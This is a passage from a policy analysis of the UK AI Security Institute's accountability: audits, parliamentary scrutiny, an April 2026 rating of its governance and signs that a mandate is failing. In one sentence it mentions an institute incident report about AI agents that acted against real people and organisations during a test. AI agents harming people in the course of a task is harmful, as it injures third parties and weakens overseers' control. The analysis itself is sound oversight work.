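An auditor with security clearance could overcome much of this. The auditor would choose 20 serious findings at random and trace each one from the first report through the developer's reply and repair to any retest. The public would see only the totals. Random selection matters because an institute that picked its own examples would naturally pick the successes.

### Audits and parliamentary reviews

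Existing audits mostly cover whole departments. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, about 11 times UK AISI's annual budget. Auditors checking sums that large have little reason to study one small directorate, even if its work is unusually important.

The government's internal auditors gave DSIT a "moderate" overall opinion for 2025–26 and warned that capacity and capability remained risks to delivery across the department. DSIT also disclosed that its board had met only twice and had not completed a formal evaluation of its own effectiveness. These findings concern general management and don't show whether UK AISI's tests were good or whether anybody used them.

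The department listed ten principal risks at the end of March 2026, and losing access to companies' models was not among them. The closest was that geopolitical change would harm economic growth, which officials rated unlikely. Six months later the White House asked American companies to withhold models from UK AISI. Losing access was the danger most likely to stop the institute's main work. But a department that spends £15.5 billion a year can't list every danger to each of its teams, and the institute may have had its own plan.

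The institute's move to the Cabinet Office will make the next comparison harder. The two departments should publish at least one set of figures calculated the same way, or readers won't be able to tell whether performance has changed.

Parliament has asked more pointed questions. The Commons business committee questioned the institute's director in October 2026 and then called for statutory powers. A UK Parliament transcript shows that the human rights committee has also taken evidence on testing before release. Committees can ask why something went wrong, but their members rarely have the time or clearance to examine test records.

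Other countries have bodies that could do the same work. The US Government Accountability Office examines federal programmes for Congress, and the European Court of Auditors could examine the EU AI Office. The American research service's briefing on federal testing is useful background, but an audit would also have to trace what companies did with CAISI's findings. The nearest equivalent for capacity building is Adan and colleagues' study of the joint exercises.

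### The April 2026 assessment of UK AISI

In April 2026 Rost published an assessment of how arrangements for governing AI are designed, not how well they perform. He rates an arrangement "strong" if working mechanisms meet a test's requirements, "adequate" if there are minor gaps, "strained" if it meets the requirements only partly and needs reform, and "failing" if it doesn't meet the core requirements.

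| Test | Question | UK AISI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the public get reasons that it could reasonably accept? | Strained |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Adequate |
| Corrigibility | Can anyone outside the company correct or halt the AI system? | Failing |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Strained |
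| Subsidiarity | Do the right levels of government make the decisions? | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement cope if part of it failed? | Strained |

Rost's rating of the institute's legitimacy as strained is fair. He bases it on ministers creating the institute without legislation, changing its mandate twice in 15 months and removing bias from its scope. The count of two changes is doubtful, since by his own account the second only formalised the first. The institute also had some democratic basis, because ministers are elected and answer to Parliament. But the rating depends on public reasons as well, and Peter Kyle's explanation that the priorities had always been the same didn't fit the founding plans.

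Rost's accountability rating for UK AISI is too generous. He supports it with the institute's published reports, its open software and scrutiny by a parliamentary committee, all of which concern whether the institute answers to the public. When he rates medical device regulation, he mainly asks whether companies answer to the regulator. UK AISI would fail by that standard because it can't impose consequences on a developer, and under his criteria a missing condition means failure.

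When the institute is instead the body that has to answer, Parliament can question its director, and ministers can replace him or cut his budget, so it can face consequences. But most of what they know about its work comes from the institute itself. For example, the AI Security Institute deserves credit for publishing its *Incident Report*, about agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test, but outsiders learned of the incident because the institute chose to tell them. Rost's criteria list dependence on self-reporting as a reason to rate accountability as strained.

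He also notes that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access before release. This gap mattered in September 2026, when no rule required the institute's director to acknowledge that he did not have access to one of Anthropic's models.

The corrigibility rating, by contrast, is too low. Rost rates UK AISI as failing because it can't compel a company to change or withhold a model. Yet he rates companies' purely voluntary commitments as strained, one level higher, because companies can correct their own systems. Companies can still do that when UK AISI tests their systems, and the tests give them better information about what to correct. His criteria use "strained" for correction that relies mainly on voluntary compliance, which describes the GPT-5.5 case well.

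Rost acknowledges that he was the only rater and that others might disagree. He lists three ratings as borderline, none of them for UK AISI. He published his criteria so that other analysts could challenge particular ratings. A government could also use the criteria to design an institute, but it shouldn't treat his ratings as a measure of UK AISI's success, because an institute with excellent legal powers could still run poor tests.

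### Signs that a mandate is failing

An early sign that an institute is failing its mandate is that nobody acts on its reports. Download counts won't show this, because students and journalists may read a report that ministers ignore. A government could require the department that receives a serious finding to reply in writing within two months and explain what it will do. If the replies are late or only thank the institute, the research isn't influencing decisions. Some replies will have to be secret, but a committee could check them in private.

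Late testing is another warning sign. An institute should record how many days each developer had between receiving the findings and releasing the model. If most findings arrive in the last two days before release, or after it, the developer has little chance to use them. The institute should count open-weight models separately, since it often can't get them before everyone else does.

A busy institute can also accumulate unfinished work, as happened with the American guidelines on misuse. An institute that keeps announcing projects should publish the age of its unfinished ones. It should also publish the number and age of repairs it hasn't retested, because a growing number would show that it can find faults faster than it can check that they are gone.

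If a partner does the same limited job in every exercise, such as translating prompts or marking answers, that is a sign that capacity building isn't working. Some partners may prefer that job, so the lead institute should ask. If a partner wants to do more, the lead institute could test after two years whether it can choose an open-weight model, design an evaluation that matters locally, run it and publish the result, all without foreign staff. If it can't, the lead institute should find out whether the partner lacks people, computing power or authority before offering another workshop.
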